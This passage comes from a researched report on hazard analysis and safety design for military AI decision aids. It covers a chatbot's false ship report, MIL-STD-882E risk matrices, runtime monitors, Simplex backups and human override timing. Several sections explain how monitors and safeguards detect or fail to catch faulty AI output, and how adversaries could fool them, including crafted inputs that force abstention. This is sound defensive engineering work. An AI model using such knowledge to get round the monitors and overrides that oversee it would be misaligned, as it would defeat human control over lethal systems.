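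Some of the claims are better supported than others. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship, while two said armed personnel were preparing to board and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN's questions.

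CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Retellings also differ on how the chatbot got its data. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, whereas in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* the analyst gave it both. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made the information up. That is plausible, but the chatbot could also have misread an ambiguous manifest or repeated a mistake in the intelligence it received.

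If the account is right, there were at least three opportunities to catch the error. The analyst could have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest but did not notice the mistake. The officials who received the report could have questioned it, but its ordinary format gave them no reason to treat it differently from one written by an analyst. The final review caught the error, perhaps because the officials had more time than the Patriot crew and could go back to the original intelligence. Neither The Maritime Executive nor Hindustan Times explains what prompted the review, so it might have been a routine step before any boarding or the result of one official's suspicion. The difference matters because the military could count on a routine step happening again.

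One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials also told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. Hindustan Times reports that the US government has no single standard for verifying these tools' output, while a Pentagon strategy from January aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel.

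### What "a human decides" secures

People made the decisions in both cases. The Patriot crew chose to fire on the Tornado. An analyst sent the report about the Chinese ship, commanders prepared a boarding, and other officials stopped it. Requiring a human decision ensures that somebody has the authority to stop an action and can answer for it afterwards. It also lets that person use information the machine lacks.

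It does not ensure that the person will recognise a mistake. For that, the person needs enough time, a source of information independent of the machine, and the freedom to disagree. The officials who stopped the boarding appear to have had all three, while the Patriot crew lacked at least the first two. Adding more people does not necessarily help. If five officers read the same AI-written report and none of them looks at the manifest, all five are relying on a single source.

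Human approval also protects against some errors better than others. If the destroyer's aid wrongly labels a fishing company's drones as hostile, a rule that the officer must approve every launch gives the officer a chance to refuse. If the aid wrongly labels an armed swarm as harmless, it recommends no launch, so the rule does not apply. The officer would have to decide to fire unprompted, and would then have less time to do it.

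## How hazards are ranked

A hazard list for the warship's aid could contain hundreds of entries, more than any programme can deal with at once. Engineers therefore rank hazards, mainly by the severity and probability of the mishap each could cause. They treat software separately because they usually cannot estimate its chance of failure from past records.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

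The Department of Defense has four severity categories, and a mishap needs to meet only one of the criteria in a row to qualify.

| Severity | Death or injury | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Significant and irreversible | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or harm that could put at least three people in hospital | Significant but reversible | $1 million to just under $10 million |
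| 3 Marginal | At least one lost working day | Moderate and reversible | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Less than $100,000 |

The matrix combines severity with the probability of the mishap over the life of one item, such as a ship.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
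| B Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, F, is for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Training and warnings cannot move a hazard to F, because the danger remains if somebody forgets the training.

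Take the hazard in which armed drones come within striking range while the destroyer does nothing effective to stop them. Sailors could die, so the severity is catastrophic. For the probability, suppose that the ship meets *n* = 20 armed swarms during its service, that aid and officer together miss each one with probability *p*, and that every missed swarm kills somebody. The chance of at least one fatal attack is:

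P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With the invented error rates in the earlier fault tree, *p* is 0.001 if the officer checks the aid independently, which makes the lifetime chance about 2%. If the officer accepts nine wrong labels out of ten, *p* is 0.009 and the chance is about 17%. MIL-STD-882E leaves most of the numerical boundaries between probability levels to the programme, which must record them. If the programme draws the line between Remote and Occasional at 10%, the risk from the same software is 1D (Serious) when the officer is assumed to check independently and 1C (High) when the officer is assumed to accept most wrong labels.

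The standard generally treats Improbable as a probability of less than one in a million. To reach that level over the ship's life, the aid and officer could miss no more than about one armed swarm in 20 million, and no navy could run enough trials to demonstrate such a rate. Even if they reached it, the risk would be Medium, the lowest rank for any catastrophic hazard that has not been eliminated.

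A hazard that is unlikely on one ship can also be expected somewhere in a fleet. With the careful officer, 70 such destroyers would suffer about 1.4 fatal attacks between them. The standard describes a Remote hazard across a fleet as "unlikely, but can reasonably be expected to occur", so an admiral should plan for the mishap even though any one captain will probably never see it.

### How software gets its level of rigour

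Hardware of a given type usually has a record of failures, but software is often written for one application and has no such record. MIL-STD-882E therefore requires engineers to consider more than severity and probability when they assess software. They must also assign the software to one of five categories according to how much control it has. This category and the severity together determine a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding.

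| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware when nobody can reliably detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware with time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards in either case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
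| 4 Influential | Gives safety-related information, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and gives no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the analysis and test tasks required for the software. It does not measure risk, but if the programme leaves any of these tasks undone, the programme must record a risk level that depends on the index. The warship's aid could plausibly receive more than one classification.

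| Classification of the aid | Index | Required analysis | Risk recorded if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 3 | Requirements and architecture | Medium |
| Informs critical decisions, with independent safeguards | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
| Prompts immediate operator action | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |

All three also require in-depth testing aimed at safety.

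The aid does not fit MIL-STD-882E's definition of influential software. That definition covers software that provides "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for marginal or negligible mishaps, and an aid that mislabels an armed swarm can get people killed. The definition also excludes software that requires the operator to act to avoid a mishap, as the officer must here. A contractor might still call the aid influential because it controls no weapon and the officer makes the decision. The contractor could also cite the standard's table, which has a cell for influential software with catastrophic consequences, so the standard is not entirely consistent.

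The second half of category 2 fits better. It covers a display that calls for an immediate, predetermined action, where a fault or delay would allow a mishap. If the ship's orders specify the response when the aid reports an armed swarm, the aid belongs in category 2. If the officer has to weigh several responses, the contractor could argue that the action is not predetermined and that category 3 applies. But category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and an officer who sees the drones only through the aid's display is unlikely to count as one.

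Categories 1 and 2 have the same index for a catastrophic hazard, so an aid that prompts an officer to fire needs the same tasks as software that fires by itself.

Learned software creates a problem at index 1. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) explain in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that code analysis includes checking that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome by itself. This works for code full of explicit rules, but a trained classifier's code is mostly arithmetic, and what it learned about drones is in its parameters. A team could therefore check every line without discovering that the aid's training data included no swarm attacks. Nagy and Sivapragasam, whose paper the Navy's ordnance safety office funded, conclude that completing all the index 1 tasks for such a function would probably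 be impossible.

When tasks are incomplete at index 1, the programme manager can pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. More funding will not help if no suitable technique exists. Nagy and Sivapragasam instead recommend reducing the possible severity or the software's control. They regard category 3 as the safest achievable category for software that supplies safety-critical information about a catastrophic hazard. On their reading, the warship's aid cannot be classed as influential.

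One worked example of the approach uses a fictional pair of robots that deliver hazardous packages. A neural network guides each robot over the last stretch by recognising the recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. Reducing the network's control requires adding another way to identify the recipient, which costs money. It is cheaper to rewrite the system's description so that the network appears to have less control, so reviewers should ask a contractor who claims category 3 to name the independent safeguards.

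The category can also change after approval. MIL-STD-882E advises engineers to reassess existing software when they connect it to other systems, as would happen if the airfield's local aid began receiving directions from a strategic one.

### The Naval Postgraduate School ratings

Cruz and colleagues rated each failure's likelihood and impact on five-level scales, rather than using either of these tables, and then classified its risk as low, moderate or high. The table gives their ratings for the ten common hazards.

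| Hazard | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt or incorrect data | Medium high | Critical | High |
| Insider threat | Medium | Critical | High |
| Attack through the network | Medium low | Critical | Moderate |
| User error or lack of training | High | Minor | Moderate |
| Component failure | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
| Weak access controls | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Power loss | Medium high | Negligible | Low |
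| Natural disaster | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Out-of-date system | Medium low | Minor | Low |
| Encryption failure | Medium low | Minor | Low |

The ranking of the top three hazards is plausible. Corrupt data can make the aid give wrong advice, an insider already has access, and a network attack is less likely because most such aids do not connect to the internet. Power loss ranks low because the team assumed the ship has a backup supply, the same remedy the team recommends. In MIL-STD-882E terms, this ranking mixes the initial risk with the risk after mitigation. A designer who sees only the "low" ranking might leave out the backup supply it depends on.

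The rating for user error is harder to defend. Cruz and colleagues called its impact minor "because the AI will be making the recommendations", but a recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. They rated the impact of corrupt data critical because it leads to wrong recommendations, and a well-trained officer is one of the few defences against wrong recommendations. User error therefore matters most when the data is corrupt. The study is also inconsistent here, since it rates the impact of limited training as moderate in the missile defence scenario.

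That scenario also includes a life-endangering failure that Cruz and colleagues rated low risk. An intercontinental missile is approaching, the aid's first recommendation is out of date, and the aid does not tell the officers about a better one. Cruz and colleagues rated the impact serious because lives are at stake, but the likelihood low because developers should program the aid to keep updating its advice. MIL-STD-882E classifies a hazard that could cause death as catastrophic, so under that standard this one could not rank below Medium.

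The same failure appears a few pages later, under the timing of the interceptors' impact. This time the team rates the likelihood as medium, the impact as critical and the risk as high. It gives the higher likelihood because the aid might not follow the same procedures as its users, but that was equally true in the first entry. A programme that sorted its work by these ratings could put the failure near the bottom of the list or near the top, depending on which entry it used.

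Cruz and colleagues then averaged the ratings to get an overall level for each mission. Missile defence has six high ratings, five moderate and four low, and was rated moderate overall. The warship has three high, five moderate and one low, and was rated high overall. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the averages are 2.1 and 2.2, and both round to moderate. The team may have weighted the ratings in some other way, but averaging is a poor method in any case, because adding a minor failure to the list lowers the average even though it gives the mission another way to fail.

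Cruz and colleagues recommended numerical analysis once real aids exist. Until then, the reasons they wrote beside each rating are more useful than the ratings, because they show readers which assumptions to challenge.

### Objections to risk matrices

Some of these problems come from the matrix's coarse categories. The catastrophic category covers both the death of one sailor and the loss of a ship with 300 aboard. Suppose one hazard has a 12% chance of killing one sailor over the ship's life, and another has an 8% chance of killing all 300. If the boundary between probability levels is 10%, the first ranks High and the second only Serious. But the expected number of deaths is 0.12 for the first and 24 for the second, which is 200 times as many.

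The probabilities may also be based on little evidence. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), an MIT master's thesis by two serving officers, drew on 23 interviews with safety engineers, programme managers, contractors and others in American defence. According to the interviews, managers of programmes with experimental components had to make up failure estimates because no reliability data existed. Interviewees also described a culture of "pencil-whipping", in which staff filled in risk assessments to meet a deadline or please a superior. Two organisations on the same project could use matrices of different sizes, or mean different things by "low probability".

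Even a carefully calculated estimate can be badly wrong. The manufacturer estimated one aircraft battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but the two malfunctions of 2013 occurred within 52,000 flight hours, according to Gregorian and Yoo. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000, so bad luck is not a credible explanation.

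Failure records for military AI are scarce. In May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a scheme for reporting AI incidents that would be the first of its kind, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Engineers might eventually be able to get real failure rates from its records.

Psychology can distort the estimates further. According to Gregorian and Yoo, people tend to mistake an accident that is hard to imagine for one that is unlikely, and to play down a risk that would be expensive to fix. People also look for one dramatic cause and overlook several small ones that add up.

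A matrix normally places each hazard separately, which hides links between failures. If all 70 destroyers run the same classifier, a flaw in one update affects every ship. Fatal attacks could then hit several ships on the same night, when the navy most needs them, rather than decades apart. The expected number of fatal attacks over the fleet's life would still be 1.4, so the hazard would stay in the same cell of the matrix.

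An enemy can make a rare failure common. Suppose the aid fails against one approach pattern in 10,000, so that a swarm arriving at random gets through with probability *p* = 0.0001. If there is a probability *q* that the enemy has discovered the pattern and will use it, the chance of failure in the next attack is:

P(failure) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*

If *q* is only 5%, the chance of failure is also about 5%, or 500 times the rate in trials. Halving the number of weak patterns would barely reduce that chance unless it also made the remaining ones harder to find. Engineers can test for *p*, but *q* depends on the enemy's intelligence services, and the navy has no good way to measure it.

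### Replies and alternatives

Defenders of the matrix value it mainly as an aid to discussion. Gregorian and Yoo found managers who liked it because everyone understood it and because it drew senior officials' attention to the highest risks. They also cite the argument that discussing a rating can be more useful than the rating itself. An engineer who has to write "Remote" beside a hazard at least makes a claim that a colleague can dispute.

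The existing standard offers partial remedies for some of the objections. Under MIL-STD-882E, representative data are preferable to verbal descriptions where data exist, and a programme can use a modified matrix with formal approval. A programme could add a severity category for the loss of a whole crew. It could also rate the armed swarm once for an enemy who knows nothing about the aid and again for an enemy who has studied it. These changes would make the assumptions easier to see but would not supply the missing data. The matrix is still a reasonable way to decide which hazards to discuss first, but it is much weaker as evidence that a learned system is safe enough.

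Gregorian and Yoo propose to keep the matrix and replace probability with "mitigation effectiveness", meaning how well the chosen measures control a hazard. Their scale has four levels:

1. The design eliminates the cause.
2. The design makes the cause less likely or keeps it under control.
3. The system or its operators detect the cause and respond.
4. Only training and procedures stand in the way.

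A team uses STPA to find the causes, rates the measures against each one, and can combine the scores when several measures work together. If the officer's training were the destroyer's only protection against a wrong label, the hazard would be rated at the weakest level, even if armed swarms rarely appeared. The team could make this assessment before the aid had any service record, and the assessment would not change if an enemy attacked more often.

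The level used in this approach is only a rough guide to effectiveness, since a well-drilled procedure can work better than a poor design measure. The scale also ignores exposure. A fairly well-controlled hazard that the crew meets every day may kill more people than a poorly controlled one that almost never arises. Gregorian and Yoo say that the existing matrix measures reliability instead of safety, but their criticism applies to how programmes misuse the matrix, since MIL-STD-882E defines probability as the likelihood of a mishap, not of a component failure. They developed their version under Leveson and applied it to a hypothetical helicopter, so their work cannot show whether it would predict accidents better than the existing matrix.

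*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader framework, adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which risk arises from the interaction of a hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the responses to it. A flawed classifier on the destroyer would be more dangerous near a fishing fleet because more people are exposed, and more dangerous still if their boats carry no equipment to identify them.

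This helps with linked failures, because an assessor has to consider how the factors affect one another. But Blanchard and colleagues still use a matrix of likelihood and severity to set limits, so the assessor eventually has to estimate likelihood, which is difficult. Their model is meant for international regulation. It might help governments decide which weapons to restrict, but an engineer would need something more detailed to choose between two designs.

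### Who sets the tolerable level

Under MIL-STD-882E, officials decide whether a ranked risk is acceptable. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". It sets no maximum, and an official with enough authority may accept even a High risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk, but the standard gives no equivalent role to the crew of a fishing boat that the ship might hit. None of the changes that Hales lists from the 2023 amendment on civilian harm adds a representative for civilians when officials accept a risk.

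In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that early risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems, established thresholds that society accepted and that defence systems still have to meet. They say that AI developers and some AI safety organisations now invoke an arms race and speculative threats to human existence to justify looser thresholds. They also object to replacing established safety terms with vague alternatives, and want democratic deliberation about how much harm to human life is acceptable.

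The warning about terms is well founded, because a company could report that its model passed a "safety evaluation" without showing anything about the probability of a mishap on a destroyer. But the argument overstates how firm the established thresholds are, at least in MIL-STD-882E. Under that standard, programmes can choose most of their numerical boundaries and officials can accept High risks, so military AI can enter service at a high level of risk without anybody formally weakening the standard.

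The case for tolerating more risk is strongest when the alternative is also dangerous. Suppose a crew without a decision aid fails to stop 10 of every 100 armed swarms, and a crew with it fails to stop 5. A fixed limit of 3 failures per 100 would keep the aid off the ship and leave the sailors worse off. A comparison with current practice would favor the aid, but the result depends on whose risk is counted. If the aid also raised the number of fishing craft hit each year from one to three, the sailors would be safer but the fishing crews would face three times the danger. An arms race gives a navy a reason to care about stopping more swarms, but it does not justify ignoring the added danger to fishing crews or accepting the aid before anyone has measured either effect.

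Blanchard and colleagues propose that a forum of many stakeholders deliberate on tolerable levels of risk. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide who belongs to the relevant community when a weapon could affect people in any country. The forum could agree on broad limits, such as a ban on certain weapons near civilians. It is unlikely to be able to settle the boundary between the Remote and Occasional probability levels for one destroyer, and a navy would be reluctant to show it the classified test results.

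### The planned revision, MIL-STD-882F

A revised standard could settle some of these questions for American programmes, but it has been slow to come. In February 2021 the Defense Department decided to set up a working group on MIL-STD-882E. Federal agencies must use non-government standards where practical, so the group could recommend adopting a civilian standard, as well as revising or cancelling the existing one.

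According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a known hazard. The Pentagon's standardization council then asked for a wider search and a list of the existing standard's gaps. None of the changes that Hales lists in the 2023 amendment alters the risk matrix or the software tables.

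By October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps and scheduled six meetings to review them. If the council approved a revision, DeLuca and Vega expected the work to proceed in increments, with revision G following F, so a subject that missed the first increment might wait years for the second. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), lists the group as updating the standard. In June 2026 GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still showed the 2023 amendment as current.

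The revision's AI content is also unsettled. Mutuel expects it to cover AI, but DeLuca and Vega do not describe the gaps, and they mention AI only in the name of a Pentagon office in the working group's structure. Neither source proposes a new control category for decision aids or a substitute for code analysis of learned software. A programme manager who classifies the warship's aid today has to use the 2012 tables.

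## Reducing risk through design

After ranking the hazards of the warship's aid, the team has to decide what to do about them. The Department of Defense lists five kinds of measure, from most to least effective. A team moves down the list when a stronger measure is not feasible or leaves too much risk.

| Order | Measure | Example on the warship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design | Engineers build no link between the aid and the launcher, so the aid cannot fire by itself |
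| 2 | Change the design to reduce severity or probability | Developers stop the model learning at sea, so an enemy cannot teach it to ignore small swarms |
| 3 | Add safety features or devices | A monitor replaces the label "harmless" with "unknown" when the radar data look unfamiliar |
| 4 | Add warnings | An alarm sounds when any unidentified group comes within a set distance |
| 5 | Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | The officer learns to check the camera picture before accepting a label |

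Measures near the bottom of the list work only if somebody notices the danger and responds correctly every time. Teams should therefore avoid using the fifth kind alone against catastrophic or critical mishaps. For example, they should not rely on training alone to catch an armed swarm that the system missed. The team must also estimate and record how much each candidate measure would reduce the risk, although cost, schedule or performance may still rule out the most effective one.

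The order is harder to apply to a decision aid than to a machine. An engineered feature is supposed to interrupt the events that lead to a mishap, but most features added to an aid only change what the officer sees. The monitor in the table stops a wrong label, but someone still has to act on "unknown", so in practice the monitor may be little more effective than a warning.

Green presents another scheme, by Bonnie Johnson, who advised the Naval Postgraduate School team. It divides safety measures into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. The safety reserves include extra checks of the training data and more time to train the model, which have no obvious place in the Pentagon's order.

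### Limits on area, time and target type

An operating envelope is the conditions of place, time, weather, target and communications in which a system has been shown to work. Designers can make software enforce parts of it. For example, before a ship goes on patrol, planners can enter the area, hours and types of target for which its decision aid may recommend firing. Outside these limits, the software withholds any recommendation to fire. Engineers can check this code line by line, which they cannot usefully do with the classifier that identifies targets.

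These limits fail when their inputs are wrong. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation, the software may misjudge which side of a boundary the ship is on. A limit on target types usually depends on the classifier's label, so a fishing drone that the aid mistakes for an armed one passes the check. Someone also has to set the limits to suit the local threat, and this was not done for the Patriot batteries in Iraq.

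### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can let a learned controller steer a vehicle while a simpler, verified one stands ready to take over. They call this the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts, which would work as follows on an uncrewed survey boat:

1. The learned controller proposes a course and speed.
2. A decision module checks whether the backup controller could still keep the boat safe afterwards.
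3. If it could not, the module rejects the proposal and gives control to the backup, which slows the boat and stops it.

The switch has to happen while recovery is still possible. If the boat travels at speed *v*, the backup takes time *t* to react and the boat then slows at rate *a*, the distance it needs is:

d = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

A boat travelling at 10 metres per second needs 110 metres to stop, assuming a one-second delay and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. If a module doesn't act until a rock is 80 metres away, the boat can't stop before reaching it.

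*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup can be much less capable than the learned controller. But the learned controller is allowed to operate only where the backup can recover, so a weak backup, or a cautious proof of what it can do, leads to early and frequent takeovers. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem for mobile robots by preparing several backups and working out the safe region for each situation during use. Their design kept the system safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Safety filters, which adjust the learned controller's commands instead of replacing them, can cause chattering, in which the commands flip rapidly back and forth.

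Most such schemes for vehicles protect the vehicle but not its task, according to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The survey boat could avoid every collision and still run out of fuel before finishing its survey.

The architecture suits steering better than identification. A verified program can stop a boat, but it cannot tell from a radar track whether a swarm intends to attack. The warship's backup would have to be a crude rule, such as "alert the crew to any unidentified group that comes within ten kilometres". Engineers can prove that the software follows this rule, but not that the rule will separate attackers from fishermen.

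### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A run-time monitor watches a learned model during use and can make it abstain, which means that it gives no answer. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide these monitors by what they look for:

- Some check whether the operating conditions are the intended ones.
- Others look for inputs unlike the training data.
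- A third group tries to predict when this particular model will be wrong.

A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and fail on familiar ones, such as an armed swarm that looks like the harmless swarms in its training data.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe two ways to estimate whether a model's answer deserves trust. One trains the model to produce a confidence value *c*, from 0 to 1, alongside its prediction *P*. During training, the software scores a blend of the prediction and the true answer *T*:

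blended answer = *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*

A low *c* reduces the error by moving the blend towards the truth, but it also adds a penalty. The model therefore learns to give a low *c* mainly when its prediction is likely to be wrong. Because *c* is not a probability, engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and find it again whenever the model changes.

The other method makes many slightly altered copies of an input, mainly changing the features that most influence the model, and counts how often the label stays the same. If 62 of 100 altered radar pictures are still labelled "harmless", the confidence is 62%. This reveals an unstable answer, but the model might give every copy of an unfamiliar drone the same wrong label. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want a separate check on the environment.

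*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes looking inside the model for the features its answer should depend on. If those features are missing, the system discards the answer, even when the model's reported confidence is high.

#### The price in false alarms

Monitors can catch many failures, but in recent civilian experiments they also raised many false alarms. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a driving system for moments when it missed at least one road user in the path ahead. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes a monitor for damaged drone blades. The table gives the share of fault-free cases in which each monitor raised an alarm.

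| Failures caught | False alarms, missed road users | False alarms, damaged blades |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | not given |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 64% | 46% |
| 95% | 76% | 69% |

In the driving test, 918 of 6,019 moments contained a miss. At the 90% setting, the monitor would catch about 826 of these and raise about 3,275 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be right. Using a short sequence of laser scans instead of a single scan cut the false alarm rate at the 95% setting slightly, from 82% to 76%. Yatbaz and colleagues call the work preliminary and do not offer it as a complete safety mechanism.

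The drone paper also reports a much better result. With the threshold set from healthy flights to give a 5% false alarm rate, the monitor detected 81% of cases with 5% blade damage and 93% of cases with 10% damage. A navy comparing products would need to know which kind of test produced each advertised figure.

Abstentions can also come in runs. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that plan equipment maintenance. The monitor kept rejected data out of its record of recent history, so one rejection made the next more likely. The warship's aid could have the same problem if it discarded one odd radar sweep and then treated the following sweep as an impossible jump. The researchers brought the rate of false abstentions below their 5% target by setting the thresholds on whole histories instead of single readings. When they then simulated equipment that switched between patterns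 of use absent from the calibration data, the rate averaged 4.0% but reached 6.1% in one of the ten repetitions.

An enemy might also cause abstentions on purpose. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that crafted inputs could push a confidence value out of its permitted range and force a system into a reduced mode. An attacker who cannot make the aid label objects "harmless" might settle for making it label them all "unknown".

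### A second means of identification

A second identifier helps only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose two independent identifiers each miss 5% of armed swarms and flag 5% of harmless ones. The designer has to choose how to combine them.

| Rule for treating a swarm as armed | Armed swarms missed | Harmless swarms flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one identifier | 5% | 5% |
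| Both must agree | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Either is enough | 0.25% | 9.75% |

Neither rule for combining them improves both columns. To improve both, the system has to respond to disagreement by gathering more evidence, which takes time.

Installing a second copy of the same classifier would add almost no protection. *GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failure is a software fault shared by identical copies. The established defence is to use different designs. For learned components, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. The warship could pair its radar classifier with an infrared camera or a receiver for identification signals.

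Even different sensors share some weaknesses. If a shared cause, such as heavy rain, accounts for a fifth of each identifier's errors, both fail together about 1.2% of the time instead of 0.25%. A friendly aircraft with broken equipment also sends no identification signal, just as an enemy would not, and this flaw contributed to the loss of the Tornado in 2003. Many fishing drones would not carry such equipment.

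### Locks, overrides and displays

A release lock prevents a launch until certain conditions hold. An attempt to fire triggers the check, which might require an officer's key, a clear path for the missile and no friendly signal from the target. If the lock takes its information from the decision aid, it repeats the aid's mistakes. It can also fail in the locked position during an attack, and a crew that has seen it block several proper launches may bypass it.

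With a manual override, the system proceeds unless a person intervenes. Suppose that software will fire 15 seconds after announcing a target. If the officer needs eight seconds to read the display, six to check the camera and two to press the button, the override comes one second too late to prevent the launch. After launch, an override can work only if the interceptor accepts an order to abort.

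Overrides will matter more if armed forces let software begin an engagement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of American targeting doctrine that officials approved in April without announcing it. The revision describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", while in what it calls current practice, people initiate actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible if the doctrine describes the future and the official described the present. But a design in which the officer only monitors would need to allow far more time for intervention than one in which nothing happens without an order.

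The officer needs to be able to reject the aid's mistaken advice to hold fire as quickly as they can override a decision to fire. This includes having a launcher that works without the aid's approval.

To use any of these controls well, the officer has to see why the aid gave its answer. A display can show the drones' tracks, the age of the data, the time left and any sensor that disagrees. It can also offer "unknown" as an answer. Cruz and colleagues cite an account that attributes the USS *Vincennes*'s shootdown of an airliner to a poor interface and the crew's overconfidence in the ship's combat system. This contradicts the account in which the crew wrongly rejected the system's identification. In either case, a clear sign that the airliner was climbing might have helped.

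A confidence figure alone can mislead. In Yatbaz and colleagues' driving experiment, the detector's highest confidence score was worse than chance at revealing missed road users. They think this happened because crowded scenes contain both more objects to miss and more that the detector recognises confidently. If the warship's display showed "98%" beside a drone that the aid had recognised, the operator could not tell from that figure whether the aid had missed another drone.

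### When there is no safe default

Fail-safe design depends on the system having a safe state to fall back to. Bloomfield and colleagues list several recovery actions: correcting the course, continuing with reduced capability, halting, or aborting and returning to the start. Halting is usually safe for a driverless supply truck on a quiet road, but not in an ambush. A warship has no safe state when the choice is whether to fire, because firing and holding fire can both kill.

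Designers therefore have to compare the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the swarm is armed, *M* the cost of leaving an armed swarm unopposed and *W* the cost of firing on a harmless one. Let *D* be the cost of waiting for another look, and assume for simplicity that the second look settles the question. The expected costs are:

- holding fire: *pM*
- firing: (1 − *p*)*W*
- waiting: *D*

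If the loss from waiting is small enough, the way to minimize expected loss is to hold fire when *p* is below *D*/*M*, fire when *p* is above 1 − *D*/*W*, and wait in between. The table sets *D* at 0.5 and the losses from the two errors at 10 and 1. These values are invented, and the rules of engagement still apply.

| Design choice | Missing an armed swarm is ten times as bad | Firing on a harmless swarm is ten times as bad |
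|---|---|---|
| Advise holding fire | Below 5% | Below 50% |
| Advise another look | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% |
| Advise firing | Above 50% | Above 95% |
| Advise firing if no time is left | Above 9% | Above 91% |
| Combine two identifiers | Either can raise the alarm | Both must agree before release |
| Respond to "unknown" | Prepare to defend the ship | Keep the weapons locked and try to make contact |
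| Place the fastest control | On the order to engage | On the order to cease fire |

For example, two aids could use the same classifier, which gives a swarm a 30% chance of being armed. The aid with the first weighting recommends another look, and firing if time runs out, while the aid with the second recommends holding fire throughout.

The harm from waiting, *D*, rises as the drones approach. Once it reaches *MW*/(*M* + *W*), which is about 0.91 under either weighting, another look is not worthwhile at any probability. After that point, an answer of "unknown" has the same effect as a decision to hold fire, because holding fire is the default when nobody gives an order. A designer who calls abstention the safe response has therefore accepted the risk to the ship without stating it.

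Giving the crew more time helps under both weightings. If the drones fly at 50 metres per second and a better sensor detects them ten kilometres further out, the crew gains 200 seconds to use the camera, call by radio or turn away. This may help more than a slightly more accurate classifier, and it requires a change to the ship rather than the AI.

### The Naval Postgraduate School's measures by phase

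Cruz and colleagues assign their measures to four phases before deployment and one after it, though many measures span several phases. The table lists the main design measures.

| Phase | Design measures |
|---|---|
| Concept refinement | Set response times, plan backup power, and decide how separate aids will share and rank recommendations |
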